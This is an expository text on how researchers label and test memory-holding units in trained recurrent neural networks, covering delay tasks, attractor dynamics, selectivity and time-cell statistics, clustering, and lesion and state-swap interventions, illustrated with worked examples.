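# Identifying memory-holding units in trained recurrent neural networks

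## Recurrent networks, delay tasks and the search for memory units

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose state at each moment depends on its input and its own previous state. That makes it a natural model of short-term memory, and neuroscientists often train RNNs on the same memory tasks that they give to monkeys and mice. The network's state consists of hidden units, each with an activity value at every time step. Researchers call a unit "delay-active" if it is more active while information must be held in memory, and "sample-selective" if its activity depends on which item is being remembered. Some networks do store the memory in the units with these labels, but others don't, and much recent work has tried to distinguish the two cases.

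### The update rule

In its simplest form, an RNN computes each new state from the last one like this:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the list of all hidden-unit activities at time t, and x(t) is the input. The matrix W holds the connection strengths between hidden units, U holds the strengths of the connections from the input, and b gives each unit a constant offset. The function f, often the S-shaped tanh, acts on each unit separately. A readout then forms the output as a weighted sum of the activities. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the rule in this form and in a continuous-time version, which modellers prefer for comparing a network with a brain. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and the weights usually stay fixed afterward.

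Suppose the network receives stimulus A or stimulus B and then no input for fifty steps. During those steps, x(t), W, U and b are the same in both kinds of trial, so only h(t) can differ. If the A state and the B state ever coincide, even for one step, then (leaving noise aside) all later states coincide too, and no readout can distinguish the trials. The information therefore has to be somewhere in the state at every step of the delay. The update rule doesn't require the same units to carry it from one step to the next, or any unit to be unusually active.

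Some models can also hold a memory in their connection strengths. Synapses in the brain can strengthen briefly after use, and a modeller can build this into an RNN by letting connection strengths vary with recent activity. Wang (2021), in *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity*, describes trained networks of this type. When the delay was short, the changed connections could hold the stimulus with little help from activity. The networks relied more on activity as the delay grew. The argument above still holds for these networks if we count the varying strengths as part of the state.

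### Three delay tasks

Delayed response is the oldest of the tasks. A monkey watches an experimenter put food into one of two wells and cover both with identical plates. An opaque screen comes down for a few seconds to a few minutes, and when it goes up again, the monkey must reach for the plate covering the food. The position of the food is the sample, the stimulus at the start of the trial that the subject has to remember. The time the screen is down is the delay period.

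In delayed match-to-sample, a test stimulus follows the delay, and the right answer depends on whether it matches the sample. In *Random Matrix Theory of Sparse Neuronal Networks with Heterogeneous Timescales*, Chotibut, Evnin and Horinouchi (2025) analyse RNNs trained on a minimal version of this task. The network receives a pulse of +1 or −1 for 250 milliseconds, nothing for another 250, and then a second pulse. The output should be +1 if the two pulses match and −1 if they differ.

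Delayed non-match-to-sample has the same events as delayed match-to-sample but reverses the rule. In *The claustrum contributes to working memory maintenance in mice*, Bhattacharjee, Juventin and colleagues (2026) let a mouse smell an odour for one second, made it wait between 5 and 60 seconds, and then presented a second odour. The mouse earned water by licking a tube if odour B followed odour A, but had to hold still if A followed A.

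The interpretation of delay activity depends heavily on the task. In delayed response, the sample already determines the answer. A monkey that sees the food go left can immediately plan to reach left and remember only that plan. A cell that fires more on "left" trials might be carrying the stimulus or the plan, and the task can't distinguish between them because the food and the reach are always on the same side. Wang raises this problem for a much-studied mouse task in which a tone or a touch on the whiskers signals whether to lick left or right. Delay activity in the premotor cortex during that task probably reflects preparation for the lick.

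In a match-to-sample task, the sample alone does not predict the correct response. With two samples and two tests in equal proportions, sample A leads to "match" half the time and to "non-match" the other half. The network cannot prepare a response until the test arrives, so delay activity that differs between A and B cannot be a plan for the response.

Activity during the delay may still not be a record of the sample, since the subject may be anticipating the test. *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited* (Funahashi, 2015) reviews work by Rainer and colleagues (1999), who had monkeys learn pairs of different objects, so that the object seen and the object expected were not the same. Some cells' activity reflected the first object and faded during the delay, while other cells' activity reflected the second and grew. A task's name doesn't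 guarantee that it requires memory of the sample rather than of a planned response. In the "match-to-sample" task in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024), monkeys had to look at whichever target appeared where the cue had been, so the cue fixed the eye movement from the start, just as in delayed response.

### Cells that fire through the delay

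The labels predate the trained networks and come from recordings of single neurons in monkeys, which two groups published independently in 1971. *Neuron Activity Related to Short-Term Memory* (Fuster and Alexander, 1971) used a delayed-response task, with a piece of apple beside one of two identical blocks. According to the counts quoted in Shores's (2014) notes on the paper, 65% of 110 units in the prefrontal cortex and 58% of 57 units in a connected part of the thalamus fired more during trials than between them. Those percentages cover the whole trial, so they include cells that fired more at the cue, during the delay, or during both. One cell's firing stayed elevated for almost the whole of delays longer than a minute.

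According to Funahashi, neither of the 1971 papers found delay firing that differed between left and right trials, although many took the firing for a memory trace. If a cell fires equally hard wherever the food is, its firing carries no information about the food's location. Such a cell is delay-active but not sample-selective in the delay, and its firing might reflect effort, expectation or attention. Fuster and Alexander themselves linked the firing to the animal's attention to information in temporary storage. Niki (1974) was the first to find delay firing that depended on the cue's position.

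Firing during the delay could reflect either the stimulus or the planned response, and Niki and Watanabe (1976) separated the two by changing the rule that connects them. In one of their tasks, a cue at the top or bottom called for a key press on the right or left. Among the cells whose delay firing distinguished the conditions, 70% followed the position of the cue and 30% the direction of the response. Takeda and Funahashi (2002) later had monkeys look 90 degrees clockwise from the cue, and found 86% and 13%, respectively.

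A cell that tracks a location during a delay may reflect attention rather than memory. Lebedev, Messinger and colleagues (2004), in *Representation of Attended Versus Remembered Locations in Prefrontal Cortex*, showed monkeys a circle that appeared in one place, travelled around the screen and stopped, usually somewhere else. The monkey had to remember the starting place while watching the circle closely, because a slight dimming or brightening signalled which of the two places to look at. In the last 800 milliseconds of the delay, 303 prefrontal cells were tuned to a location. Of these, 61% were tuned only to the attended place, 16% only to the remembered place, and 23% to both. In an ordinary delay task the two places are the same, so all of these cells might have been mistaken for memory cells. The proportions varied with the recording site, and in the upper part of the region 70% of the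 tuned cells carried some signal about the remembered place.

Averaging over many trials can also show steady firing that no single trial contains. Panichello and colleagues recorded hundreds of prefrontal units at once and tried to decode the cue moment by moment. The information came and went, with "On" states lasting an average of about 190 milliseconds and "Off" states about 150. The position of the cue explained 8.2% of the variance in firing during On states and 0.7% during Off states. During Off states, the pattern of correlated firing between pairs of cells still differed from cue to cue, which the group takes as a sign that synapses hold the memory in those periods. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is correlational.

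### Attractors

The standard explanation for why a cell keeps firing after its stimulus has gone is feedback, in which cells excite one another in a loop and so sustain the activity. Theorists describe this in terms of attractors, which a network of one unit is enough to explain. If the unit feeds back on itself with strength w and receives no input, its activity h follows h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t)).

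A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. With w = 0.5 the only fixed point is zero, so the unit's activity shrinks back to zero after any sample and the memory fades. With w = 2 there are three fixed points: zero, about 0.96 and about −0.96. Zero is now unstable, since any small push moves the activity away from it. The other two are stable. If a disturbance moves the unit from 0.96 to 0.8, the next two steps bring it to 0.92 and then 0.95. These two states are discrete attractors, separate states to which the network returns after a small disturbance. A sample that pushes the unit up leaves it at 0.96 and one that pushes it down leaves it at −0.96, so the unit can store one bit indefinitely.

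If the tanh is removed and w = 1, the rule becomes h(t+1) = h(t). Every value is then a fixed point, so the unit can store a quantity, such as the frequency of a vibration. A larger network can do the same with a line attractor, which is a continuous row of fixed points. Disturbances off the line die away, but the state can stay at any point along it. Wang compares attractors to the valleys of a golf course, where a ball comes to rest at the bottom, and a line attractor to a flat stretch where the ball can stop anywhere.

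A small change in w disrupts the flat stretch. With w = 0.99 instead of 1, only 37% of the stored value remains after a hundred steps. Khona and Fiete (2021) explain in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* that the feedback in a linear network of this kind has to cancel the decay precisely. Trained networks tend to do this only approximately. Yang and Wang describe an RNN trained to compare two vibration frequencies. During the delay, its states converged to different fixed points for different first frequencies, and these points roughly formed a line. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines a memory network that appeared to have a continuous ring of resting states, and finds a loop that joins two fixed points, with slow drift between them.

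The usual method for finding an RNN's fixed points directly, from Sussillo and Barak (2013), searches for states h where ½‖F(h) − h‖² is as close to zero as possible, where F(h) is the result of one update. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) still presents this method as the way to start analyzing a trained network. The derivatives of F at the states it finds show which small disturbances die out and which grow. In the match-to-sample networks that Chotibut and colleagues study, the first cue sends the state to one of two stable fixed points. The second cue moves it to one of four, one for each ordered pair of cues, and the readout only has to separate the two matching pairs from the others.

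Whether brains work this way is less settled. Wang reviews experiments from the 2010s in which a flash of light briefly silenced part of a mouse's premotor cortex during the delay. The population activity then returned to one of two endpoints, and the endpoint predicted which way the mouse would lick, even when the mouse chose the wrong side. Discrete attractors would produce this result. However, in *A State Space Approach for Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Durstewitz (2016) fitted small RNNs to recordings from rats in a memory task and found that the fitted networks rarely had more than one stable state. They held memories through slow changes in their activity instead. Either mechanism could produce firing that lasts through a delay of a few seconds.

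Even where there is an attractor, it is a property of the whole network. Khona and Fiete point out that in the classic attractor model, the Hopfield network, different memories share many of the same cells. Separate groups of cells for separate memories are a special case, which requires cells within a group to excite each other and inhibit the rest. So even if the attractor account is correct, it does not justify calling a particular cell the memory of A.

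### Correlation and storage

Suppose the one-unit memory with w = 2 has a second unit, which copies the first at every step but has no outgoing connections. The copy is sample-selective throughout the delay, and any statistical test that labels the original will label the copy too, yet deleting the copy changes nothing else in the network. Conversely, a hundred units might each shift so slightly with the sample that none is labeled, while a readout that sums them recovers the sample perfectly.

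A unit's label therefore describes a correlation between its activity and a task variable in a particular part of the trial. Describing the mechanism requires explaining what preserves the information through the delay and what the output uses to produce the answer. A network may keep the sample in one set of units and read it out through another.

In animals, it is hard to show how a neuron labelled by its activity contributes to memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted the cells they recorded in the claustrum, a thin structure deep in the mouse brain, into about 25% "stimulus" neurons, 60% "delay" neurons and 15% inhibited ones. They also found that making the claustrum less excitable during the delay harmed memory. This is good evidence that the claustrum matters for memory, but it does not show that the delay neurons are responsible, because the intervention was not confined to them.

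An RNN has no such limits. A researcher can read every weight, record every unit, switch off any units for any part of a trial, and run the identical trial again. Experiments on trained networks can therefore determine whether the units labeled as memory units preserve the sample or supply it to the output, or merely vary along with it.

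## How units are labelled and how the labels are tested

To label units, a researcher first freezes the trained network's weights, runs many trials and records every unit's activity at every time step. In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) recorded 5,000 trials from each of their long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of RNN in which learned gates control how much of its old value each unit keeps. Each network had 128 hidden units and answered more than 90% of trials correctly. Lin and colleagues rescaled each unit's activity by its own minimum and maximum, then averaged it over trials at each time step. The plot of this average against time is the unit's tuning curve.

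Timing labels come from a unit's tuning curve, while sample-selectivity labels usually come from its mean activity in a chosen window of each trial. The choice of window limits what a selectivity label can mean, because a unit that distinguishes the samples while they are on may return to baseline one time step later.

### Scores for telling samples apart

The simplest score is the discrimination index, which divides the difference between two mean activities by their sum:

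DI = (r_A − r_B) / (r_A + r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the unit's mean activities in the window on trials with sample A and sample B. For firing rates, which cannot be negative, the index runs from −1 (active only on B trials) to +1 (active only on A trials). LSTM units have activities between −1 and 1, so the formula can fail. For example, means of 0.30 and −0.29 give an index of 59. A modeller therefore has to shift or rescale the activities first. The index also does not account for how much the activity varies from trial to trial.

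Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, applied this index to an LSTM with 380 units that steered a simulated animal through a T-shaped maze. A low or high tone halfway up the stem signalled whether the reward was in the left or right arm, and the turn came five steps later. One index compared left-turn and right-turn trials, using activity averaged between the tone and the turn. The other compared activity at two phases of the task, the tone and the choice, averaged over both kinds of trial. Significantly more units had a large index for phase than for turn direction. Griffin and colleagues (2007) had reported the same pattern in the rat hippocampus.

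The number of units with each label mostly follows the layout of the task, so it doesn't show that phase was more important to the network than direction. The walls have different colours at the two places, and the tone sounds at only one of them, so a unit that merely responds to its input will have a large phase index. The input on the way up the stem doesn't indicate direction. Yet the trained network always turned the correct way, so its state must have carried the direction for all five steps, whether in a few units or in small differences across many. As in delayed response, the turn index can't separate memory from planning.

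A score that does take variability into account is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the unit is more active on a randomly chosen A trial than on a randomly chosen B trial, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (number of A–B pairs in which A is higher + ½ × number of ties) / (n_A × n_B)

Suppose a unit's activity is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on three A trials and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three B trials. Activity is higher on the A trial in eight of the nine possible A–B pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 means the unit doesn't distinguish the samples, and an AUC of 0 or 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly.

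With few trials, an AUC can be far from 0.5 by chance. A shuffle test estimates how likely this is. The researcher keeps the activities, randomly reassigns the labels "A" and "B" to trials, and recomputes the AUC, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled AUCs are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one, the unit counts as selective.

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test does nearly the same thing without the shuffling. It ranks all the trials by activity, from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks of the A trials to give R_A. Subtracting the smallest value that this sum could have gives

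U = R_A − n_A(n_A + 1)/2 = n_A × n_B × AUC

In the example, the A trials have ranks 3, 5 and 6, so U is 14 − 6 = 8, and 8/9 is again the AUC. The distribution of U when there is no real difference is known, so the test can give a p-value directly.

Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2026), in *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, used a one-sided version of this test. Their networks of 1,000 units performed a match-to-sample task in which a cue set one of two rules, either to answer +1 for a match or to reverse the answers. They averaged each unit's activity over the 250 milliseconds in which the cue was on, and labelled the unit by the rule under which it was more active. Because the label is based only on activity during the cue, it does not show whether the unit still distinguishes the rules a second later, when the network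 has to apply them.

### Scores for time cells and ramping cells

A time cell should be active at a particular moment of the delay. The usual score comes from work on cells that fire at particular places, and Lin and colleagues write it as

I = Σ p(t) λ(t) log₂(λ(t)/λ̄)

The sum runs over the time steps. λ(t) is the unit's average activity at step t, λ̄ is its average over the whole period, and p(t) is the share of the period that step t takes up. A flat tuning curve scores zero. In a 40-step delay, a unit with activity 1 at a single step and 0 elsewhere scores 0.13. A unit with activity 1 for half of the delay scores 0.5, although its activity indicates the time much less precisely, because the score also increases with activity. The score therefore means little until the researcher compares it with scores from shuffled versions of the same unit's activity.

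Lin and colleagues tested each candidate time cell against 100 shuffles of its activity. For each shuffle, they slid the activity on every trial by a random number of steps, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and then averaged across trials. Sliding preserves the shape of the activity on each trial but destroys its alignment with time in the trial. A candidate had to score above the 99th percentile of the shuffles. Any unit whose activity changes in the same way on every trial will tend to pass, whether it peaks sharply or just drifts, so the test is much broader than the name "time cell" suggests.

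For ramping cells they fitted a straight line, λ(t) ≈ a + bt, and required a p-value of at most 0.05 and a correlation between activity and time of at least 0.9 in absolute value, since falling ramps have negative correlations. The correlation threshold determines which units pass, because with 40 time steps a correlation of only 0.31 already gives p = 0.05. The correlation measures how straight the curve is, not how steep. If a unit passed, they subtracted the line before computing temporal information, so one unit could receive both labels.

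Lin and colleagues also required both kinds of candidate to be reliable. They computed one tuning curve from the odd-numbered trials and one from the even-numbered trials, and required the correlation between them to exceed the 99th percentile of correlations from 100 shuffled pairs. This removes curves produced by a few unusual trials. Aquino and colleagues used the same split to score the whole population. In each half of the trials, they measured every unit's difference in activity between the two samples. They then correlated the differences from one half with those from the other and converted the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). A high score means that the pattern of differences across units is similar in both halves.

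The timing labels can depend on the length of the delay as well as on the unit. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied these criteria to a state space model, a recurrent model with a linear update rule, and classed 21.0% of its units as time cells and 61.8% as ramping cells. During the delay, each unit's state rotates at its own speed, like the hand of a clock, and the recorded activity is the hand's horizontal position. If a unit makes half a turn in a 30-step delay, its activity moves steadily from one extreme to the other, and it is classed as a ramping cell. In a 100-step delay, the same unit makes more than one and a half turns, so its activity falls, rises and falls again, and it loses the label even though it works the same way.

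### Clustering whole response profiles

A researcher can also group units by their activity across the whole trial, rather than testing one property at a time. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, recorded neurons in two regions of the mouse cortex during a match-to-sample task with high and low tones and a second delay before the response. They described each neuron with 16 numbers: its activity during each of the two tones and the late part of each delay, for each of the four possible tone pairs.

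They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each neuron as a point in a 16-dimensional space and describes the points as a sum of K bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread. A larger K never fits worse if the fitting works properly, so the choice of K needs a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion supplies one:

BIC = m ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here m is the number of parameters, n the number of neurons and L the likelihood of the data under the best fit. BIC was lowest with four clusters for the 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and three for the 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. Osako and colleagues named some of these clusters "stimulus" or "memory maintenance" according to when they carried information, so the labels are still based on activity.

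A mixture model can also report several clusters where there are none. If the points form a single curved cloud, for instance, several bell shapes will fit it better than one. A separate test asks whether the profiles are more alike than a single bell-shaped cloud would make them. This test, ePAIRS, is the "elliptical" version of the projection angle index of response similarity (PAIRS), and it works with the angles between profiles:

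cos θ = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The angle between two units' activity profiles is zero when the units have the same pattern of activity, even if one is twice as active. For each unit, the researcher finds the few others with the smallest angles to it (Osako and colleagues used three) and averages those angles. The researcher then draws the same number of artificial units from one Gaussian cloud and computes their angles in the same way. If the real angles are significantly smaller, the profiles bunch together more than expected by chance. When profiles contain many time points, researchers often compress them first. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) reduces them to 26 components that capture 98% of the variance.

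The original PAIRS index summarises the comparison in one number:

PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random

Each θ is a median angle. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) reports an index of 0.67 to 0.70 for 2,380 cells, so the real angles were about a third of the random ones. However, angles can be small without clusters. If units vary mostly along two of eight dimensions, they will point in roughly similar directions, and comparing them with artificial units that vary equally in all eight will make them look clustered. ePAIRS corrects for this by giving the artificial units the same variances and covariances as the data.

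Activity in both regions that Osako and colleagues recorded passed the ePAIRS test (p < 0.001), but activity from before the first tone did not. This is good evidence that the profiles were not a random mixture. It doesn't establish that there were exactly four or three groups, because a continuum that is denser in some directions than others would also pass.

### A worked example

The numbers in the following table are invented. A network of four units receives sample A or sample B and, after a ten-step delay, must report which one it received. Each pair of numbers gives the average activity on A trials and on B trials.

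| Unit | Before sample | During sample | Delay step 1 | Delay step 5 | Delay step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.04 |

Unit 1 is sample-selective only while the sample is on, with a discrimination index of 0.64 that drops to zero throughout the delay. Unit 2 is delay-active and never selective. Unit 3 is selective in the delay, with an index of 0.5. Its activity rises after A and falls by the same amount after B, so it isn't delay-active on average and a search for delay-active units would miss it.

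Unit 4 has the most labels, although all it does is lose a fifth of its activity at every step. It is delay-active because its average activity in the delay is above baseline. It is a ramping cell because the correlation between its activity and time is −0.96. It is also sample-selective in the delay. Its discrimination index stays at 0.33 from the first step to the last because the decay shrinks the difference and the sum in the index by the same proportion.

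Suppose that independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every value. Units 1 and 2 carry no information about the sample during the delay. At the last step, a readout of unit 3 alone would identify the sample correctly on about 98% of trials, compared with fewer than 60% for unit 4 alone. But averaging unit 4's activity over the whole delay gives an AUC of 0.999, because the differences in the first few steps are large, even though its AUC at the last step is 0.62. Unit 4 could hold the memory for a delay of two or three steps, while unit 3 could hold it for all ten.

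### Chance, noise-free networks and sorted heatmaps

At a 5% threshold, one untuned unit in twenty passes. In a network of 128 units that makes about six "selective" units when nothing is selective. Aquino and colleagues give a formula for judging such counts, which they apply to their decoding and discriminability scores. If N tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the number of false positives follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of more than K of them is

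P = 1 − binomialCDF(K; N, 0.05)

If 128 untuned units are each tested at the 5% level, 11 or more will pass by chance almost 6% of the time, so only a count of 12 or more is surprising. Even 12 is too low for an RNN, because the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Recurrent units drive one another, so one chance fluctuation can make many of them pass together. Testing all 128 units at each of 40 time steps gives 5,120 tests and about 256 false positives. Running a one-sided test in both directions, each at 5%, passes a tenth of untuned units.

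A network without noise has the opposite problem, because every difference is real, however small. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.500000 after A and 0.500001 after B. Activity is then lower on every A trial than on every B trial, so the AUC is 0. Four trials of each sample are enough for significance (p = 0.03), because only 2 of the 70 ways to divide eight trials into two groups of four separate them completely. More trials will keep lowering the p-value, although each is an exact copy of an earlier one and adds no evidence. Odd and even trials will also agree perfectly. A modeller can add noise or set a minimum size for the difference. Applying the same test to an untrained network also helps, because units with random connections can be selective too.

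Another illusion comes from sorting units by the time of their peak activity. Papers on time cells often show the sorted units as rows of a heatmap, in which a bright diagonal band runs from the first step of the delay to the last. Pure noise gives a similar band, because every row of random numbers has its highest value somewhere and sorting the rows by that position lines the peaks up. Lin and colleagues warn that in a recurrent network, whose activity is always changing, this sorting is "bound to result in a sequence." If the order is found from half of the trials and used to plot the other half, a band produced by noise disappears.

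A unit may not have a fixed role even in a reliable sequence. Lu and colleagues trained their model with 30-step delays and then ran it with a 100-step delay. The heatmap again showed a sequence filling the whole delay, but only after they re-sorted the units. A unit that peaked a third of the way through the short delay did not necessarily peak a third of the way through the long one. The population covered both delays, so a readout might still decode elapsed time from it, but the label "time cell for the early delay" would not carry over from one delay to the other.

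### Interventions

All of these scores are correlations, so a researcher has to intervene in the network to test what a labelled unit does.

A lesion sets a unit to zero and lets the other units react. In an LSTM, which keeps an internal store behind each unit's visible activity, Lin and colleagues set both the store and the activity to zero at every step. If the network then fails, the unit was needed for something, which may or may not have been memory. Zero can also be an abnormal value for the unit. Unit 3 in the worked example has an activity of 0.6 or 0.2 during the delay, and zero is closer to 0.2, its value for "B". After the lesion the network might answer "B" every time and still be right on half of the trials, so accuracy is best checked separately for each sample.

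A timed lesion silences units for only part of the trial. Osako and colleagues trained RNNs to reproduce activity they had recorded, then silenced one cluster at a time during a tone or a delay. Silencing a unit that loads the memory should affect the answer if done while the sample is on, and silencing a unit that preserves the memory should affect it if done during the delay. If the answer recovers after the lesion ends, other units still had the information and could restore it.

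Readout-only silencing blocks the chosen units' signals to the output layers but not to the other units. Lin and colleagues ran the network normally, copied its activity at each step, set the chosen units to zero in the copy and passed only the copy to the layers that select the action. This shows whether the output depends directly on those units. If a lesion harms performance but readout-only silencing does not, the units matter through their effect on the rest of the network.

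Cutting or weakening connections tests the route between units rather than the units themselves. Osako and colleagues silenced the projection from one cluster to another during the tones. Aquino and colleagues halved the weights between groups of units that they had labelled by their response to the rule cue. In one network, weakening the inhibition onto inhibitory units that preferred the "reverse" cue made the network follow the ordinary rule whichever cue it got. Across 20 networks, weakening connections between inhibitory units severely impaired performance, while weakening those between excitatory units had very little effect. This comparison tests types of connection more than the labels. But when Aquino and colleagues weakened connections between inhibitory units with opposite preferences, performance fell more on one kind of trial than on the other, which a general loss of inhibition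 would not easily explain.

It is also possible to push the whole state in a chosen direction. A common choice is a coding dimension, a weighted combination of units that separates the conditions, such as the difference between the average states after A and after B:

v = (m_A − m_B) / ‖m_A − m_B‖

In the middle of the delay, the researcher replaces the state h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the push. If a push toward A on a B trial makes the network answer "A", and equally large pushes in random directions don't, then the state's position along v controls the answer. A very large push is weaker evidence, because it can move the network into states it never reaches on its own.

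Swapping states between trials avoids some of this artificiality because each unit is given a value it really takes, although the combination of values may be new to the network. The researcher runs an A trial and a B trial to the same step of the delay, swaps the activity of some units between them, and lets both trials continue. If the answers switch, the swapped units carried enough information to determine them. Swapping all the other units instead can show whether those would have been enough on their own.

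The four-unit example shows how the results can differ. Suppose unit 1 sets unit 3 while the sample is on, and unit 2 supplies the steady input unit 3 needs to stay at 0.6 or 0.2. The output reads only unit 3, and unit 4 has no outgoing connections.

| Intervention | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion for the whole trial | fails | fails | fails | no effect |
| Timed lesion in the delay | no effect | fails | fails | no effect |
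| Readout-only silencing at the end | no effect | no effect | fails | no effect |
| Swap between A and B trials in the delay | no effect | no effect | answers switch | no effect |

Unit 3 stores the sample. Unit 2 keeps the store working but has the same activity after either sample. Swapping can distinguish these two units, but lesioning cannot. Unit 4, which has the most labels, has no effect in any row.

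### When removing a unit changes nothing

A lesion that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that impairs performance. The unit may be irrelevant, like unit 4, or other units may carry the same information. When many units share the memory, removing any one of them barely changes the network's answer, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them holds the memory.

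A result from language models shows how large this gap can be. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a transformer, which is not an RNN, with units designed to be easy to interpret. Each unit multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1, so it works like "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the bottom layer separated common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing its output changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats, which means the probability of the correct next word changed by less than about 0.1%.

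Oskin then removed the distinction itself from the layer's output. If v is the direction that separates function words from content words, the operation is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This deletes the component of h along v, whichever units contributed to it. It did 148 times as much harm as deleting a random direction, and the harm was greater at function words than elsewhere. For another unit, which marked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Deleting a random direction among the layer's 768 dimensions probably does little harm, so these ratios don't show how much the model's overall performance dropped. They do show that the model used the feature each unit's label described, even though it could do without the unit.

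The same redundancy appeared on a larger scale. When Oskin removed these units from one layer at a time, the increases in loss added up to about 3.5 nats, but removing them from every layer at once increased the loss by 5.16 nats. Some layers had seemed nearly dispensable on their own because other layers compensated for the missing units.

Lesion studies of RNNs can guard against this by removing units in growing groups. Lin and colleagues removed five units of a given type, then five more at a time, up to 125 of the 128, and repeated the process with 50 random selections for each type in each network. They did the same with units chosen regardless of label. Without that comparison, a fall in accuracy after removing 40 time cells might mean only that removing any 40 units lowers accuracy.

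## Storage and comparator units in the first trained models

If feedback alone can keep neurons firing after a stimulus ends, a network trained to remember might develop units that resemble the delay-active neurons in monkeys. Zipser (1991) trained such a network in *Recurrent Network Model of the Neural Mechanism of Short-Term Active Memory* and found units like these. In a second model from Zipser's group seven years later, some hidden units stored the sample and others compared it with the test.

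### A network that holds a number

Zipser's network has two inputs: a stimulus s, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and a cue c, which is either 0 or 1. Both inputs connect to all of the hidden units, which also connect to one another.

The units follow the update rule from the first section, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) in place of tanh. The values of σ lie between 0 and 1, so a modeller can read a unit's activity as a firing rate. The biases are fixed at negative values, which keep activity low when the units receive no input.

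One unit serves as the output. When the cue is 1, the output must take the value of the stimulus and hold it until the next cue. Between cues, the cue input is 0 and the stimulus keeps changing at random, but these changes must not affect the output. The cue therefore acts as a gate that controls when a stimulus value enters memory.

The shape of σ lets a unit act as a gate even though the network only adds its inputs. As an invented example, suppose a unit has a weight of 4 from the stimulus, a weight of 4 from the cue and a bias of −6. With the cue off, raising the stimulus from 0 to 1 raises the unit's activity only from 0.002 to 0.12, because the unit stays on the flat part of the curve. With the cue on, the same change raises it from 0.12 to 0.88.

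McAuley, Anderson and Port (1992), in *Sensory Discrimination in a Short-Term Trace Memory*, rebuilt the model with nine hidden units to study how people compare the loudness of two tones. They trained it for about 60,000 trials, each with a random hold of 2 to 12 steps, until the mean squared error was close to 0.01, which is a typical error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then turned both inputs off and started the network from 50 random states. The output sank slowly toward a single resting value near zero. Some runs were still far from that value after 50 steps, although no training trial had a hold longer than 12.

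This network does have an attractor, which is the state it reaches once it has forgotten. The memory is the slow drift toward that state, so the network can hold a graded quantity for a while but not permanently. As the network drifts, the memory of a loud tone gradually becomes the memory of a quieter one. McAuley and colleagues thought this was probably wrong as a model of people, who should instead become less certain of the loudness.

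Zipser reported that the hidden units' activity over time matched that of memory-associated neurons in monkeys. The match is more interesting because training set a target only for the output unit, so the other units' activity was a by-product. But the training required a unit with sustained activity, so one was bound to appear.

Zipser, Kehoe and colleagues (1993), in *A spiking network model of short-term active memory*, then built a version whose units fire in spikes, and compared these units with 179 neurons from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. Almost every unit in the model resembled some of the recorded neurons, but a brain region could contain all of the model's types of unit and many others that the model lacks.

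### One unit that holds a value by itself

McAuley and Stampfli (1993), in *Analysis of the Effects of Noise on a Model*, a paper published in 1994, showed that a single unit reproduces much of this behaviour. The unit feeds back on itself with strength w and has a bias b:

x(t+1) = σ(w x(t) + b)

If b = −w/2, then x = 0.5 is always a fixed point, because the total input to σ is zero there and σ(0) = 0.5. Each step multiplies a small deviation from 0.5 by the slope of the update rule at that point, which is w x(1 − x) = w/4. If w is below 4, the deviation shrinks, every starting value ends up at 0.5, and the unit loses its stored value. If w is above 4, the deviation grows and the unit moves to one of two stable fixed points, one on each side of 0.5.

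At w = 8, this unit is equivalent to the tanh unit with w = 2 from the first section, on a different scale. Its fixed points lie near 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, and the middle one is unstable and acts as a threshold. A unit that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.69, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97, while one that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.31, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03. The slope near the outer two fixed points is 0.17, so each step removes about five-sixths of any small disturbance.

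The bias doesn't have to be exactly −w/2. As it moves away from that value, one of the stable fixed points approaches the unstable one until the two merge and vanish. McAuley and Stampfli located the boundary from the fact that the slope at the merging point is exactly 1. In the notation used here, this gives

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4/w))/2 and b = ln(x/(1 − x)) − w x

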